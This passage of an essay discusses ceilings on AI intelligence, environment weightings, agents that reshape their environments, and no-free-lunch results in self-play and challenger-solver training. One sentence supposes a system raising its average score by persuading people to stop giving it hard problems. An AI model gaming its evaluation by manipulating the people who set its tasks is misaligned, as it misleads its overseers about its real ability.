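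These results show that human mathematicians had not reached the ceiling on these problems. This conclusion doesn't depend on a weighting, since having a proof is better than not having one. But the results only give a lower limit for the overall ceiling. Suppose problems like these carry 5 percent of the total weight, and humans average 0.4 on them and machines 0.9. An agent that matched the machines on these problems and humans on everything else would be only 0.025 ahead of humans overall. If the problems carried half the weight, it would be 0.25 ahead.

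Mathematics also suits machines unusually well because a system can try many proofs and discard the ones that fail a mechanical check. Nobody has such a check for a good marriage or a wise foreign policy. Even within mathematics, proving a theorem and explaining it are different tasks. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide to the proof for human readers. Two days after the announcement, the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove, although the Lean proof was complete. That may only be because he had so little time.

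Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, and sometimes to make surprising mistakes in areas where it is otherwise brilliant. If they are right, an AI's performance in one area is weak evidence of how it will perform in another. Mukunda's column also gives a reason for slower progress that doesn't involve the theorems: the more one knows, the harder it becomes to learn more.

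### Agents that change their environment

A capable agent can change which problems it meets, though comparisons between humans and AI usually treat the problems as fixed. Agent A from the earlier example scores 0.9 in one kind of environment and 0.2 in another, while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.6. If the first kind has 40 percent of the weight, B averages 0.52 and A averages 0.48. Suppose A can turn half of the second kind into the first, much as people paved roads because wheels work badly in mud. The first kind then has 70 percent of the weight, which raises A's average to 0.69 and lowers B's to 0.46 if B has to work in the world A has changed.

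Chollet argues that intelligence can grow only through a "co-evolution" of the mind, its body and its environment, and that this slows its growth. But an agent that can rebuild its surroundings may be able to speed up this process. Yudkowsky asks why a more powerful intelligence couldn't use up the opportunities in its environment much faster than humans do, and so create new ones.

Legg and Hutter's definition already allows for such changes, because paving a road and then driving on it happen in the same environment. The agent's score includes the later benefits, and the weights on environments stay fixed.

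If people take the weights from today's tasks, such as current jobs, the ceiling they calculate can be wrong for an agent that changes those tasks. They may also leave out the tasks on which a stronger agent would gain the most. In Yudkowsky's example, someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner wouldn't have recognized it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how pressure and temperature are related. But a rising average needn't mean greater ability, because a system could raise its score by persuading people to stop giving it hard problems.

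In a related case, Wolpert and Macready argue that the theorem holds when the goal is to design an organ that senses light, however complicated the evolutionary process is. It may fail when the goal is an organism that will survive the years after a major change to its ecosystem, because success then depends on conditions that the search never sampled, just as a player's success can depend on an opponent it has yet to meet.

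### Free lunches in self-play

In self-play, players train against each other to produce a champion, which then faces an outside opponent. Wolpert and Macready proved that some ways of producing a champion are better than others, even when all possible games count equally.

In their smallest example, the champion has two strategies, the opponent has two replies to each, and each combination ends in a win or a draw for the champion, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible games. The opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the champion, so a strategy guarantees a win only if it wins against both replies. Suppose a coach can watch two practice rounds before choosing the champion's strategy.

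| Practice rounds | Games in which the chosen strategy guarantees a win |
|---|---|
| None | 4 of 16 |
| Each strategy against one reply | 6 of 16 |
| One strategy against both replies | 7 of 16 |

If the coach tests one strategy against both replies, that strategy wins both rounds in 4 of the 16 games. In the other 12, the coach switches to the untested strategy, which guarantees a win in 3 of them. If the coach instead tests each strategy once, at least one wins its round in 12 games, but the strategy the coach then picks also beats the other reply in only 6 of them.

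The original theorem requires the score to depend only on the values found during the search, but here it depends on the champion's worst result against any reply, whether or not the search tried it. Practice rounds therefore reveal part of what the score will measure, much as a learner that remembers its examples does better when tested on them again.

One coach can even do at least as well as another in every game. For example, a strategy that has drawn once can't guarantee a win, so a coach who avoids such strategies whenever possible never does worse than one who prefers them.

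The opponent doesn't have to be perfect either. In one case that Wolpert and Macready calculated, the better choice's expected payoff was 0.25 higher than the worse one's, whether the opponent knew a quarter of the payoffs or all of them. Service and Tauritz, in *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, later found another free lunch of this general kind.

But the advantage can be small. Suppose there are ten strategies and ten replies, the payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coach can watch ten of the 100 combinations. The champion's guaranteed payoff averages 0.091 without practice, 0.100 if the coach watches each strategy against one reply, and 0.123 if the coach watches one strategy against all ten. So the result removes an objection to improvement through self-play, but it doesn't imply that self-play will take a system far beyond humans.

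Self-play also changes the maximum, because the opponent is part of the environment. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that improves game-playing programs against a fixed opponent. Once less than 5 percent of the possible improvement remains, the system looks for a stronger opponent so that progress can be measured again. A new champion becomes the opponent only if it wins at least 60 percent of its games in a confirmation tournament and its improvement is statistically significant.

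Beating the previous champion isn't always progress, though. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chooses paper beats one that always chooses rock but loses to one that always chooses scissors, and the scissors player loses to the rock player. Each new champion wins every game against the previous one but is just as easy to exploit.

With language models, designers also have to decide what counts as winning. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes methods in which one model, the challenger, sets problems and another, the solver, answers them. In one of these methods, the challenger earns rewards for problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the solver. Any choice of rewards biases what the models learn, and the challenger's choice of problems acts as a weighting over environments. A solver can therefore keep improving on the challenger's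 problems without getting better at the problems people need solved.
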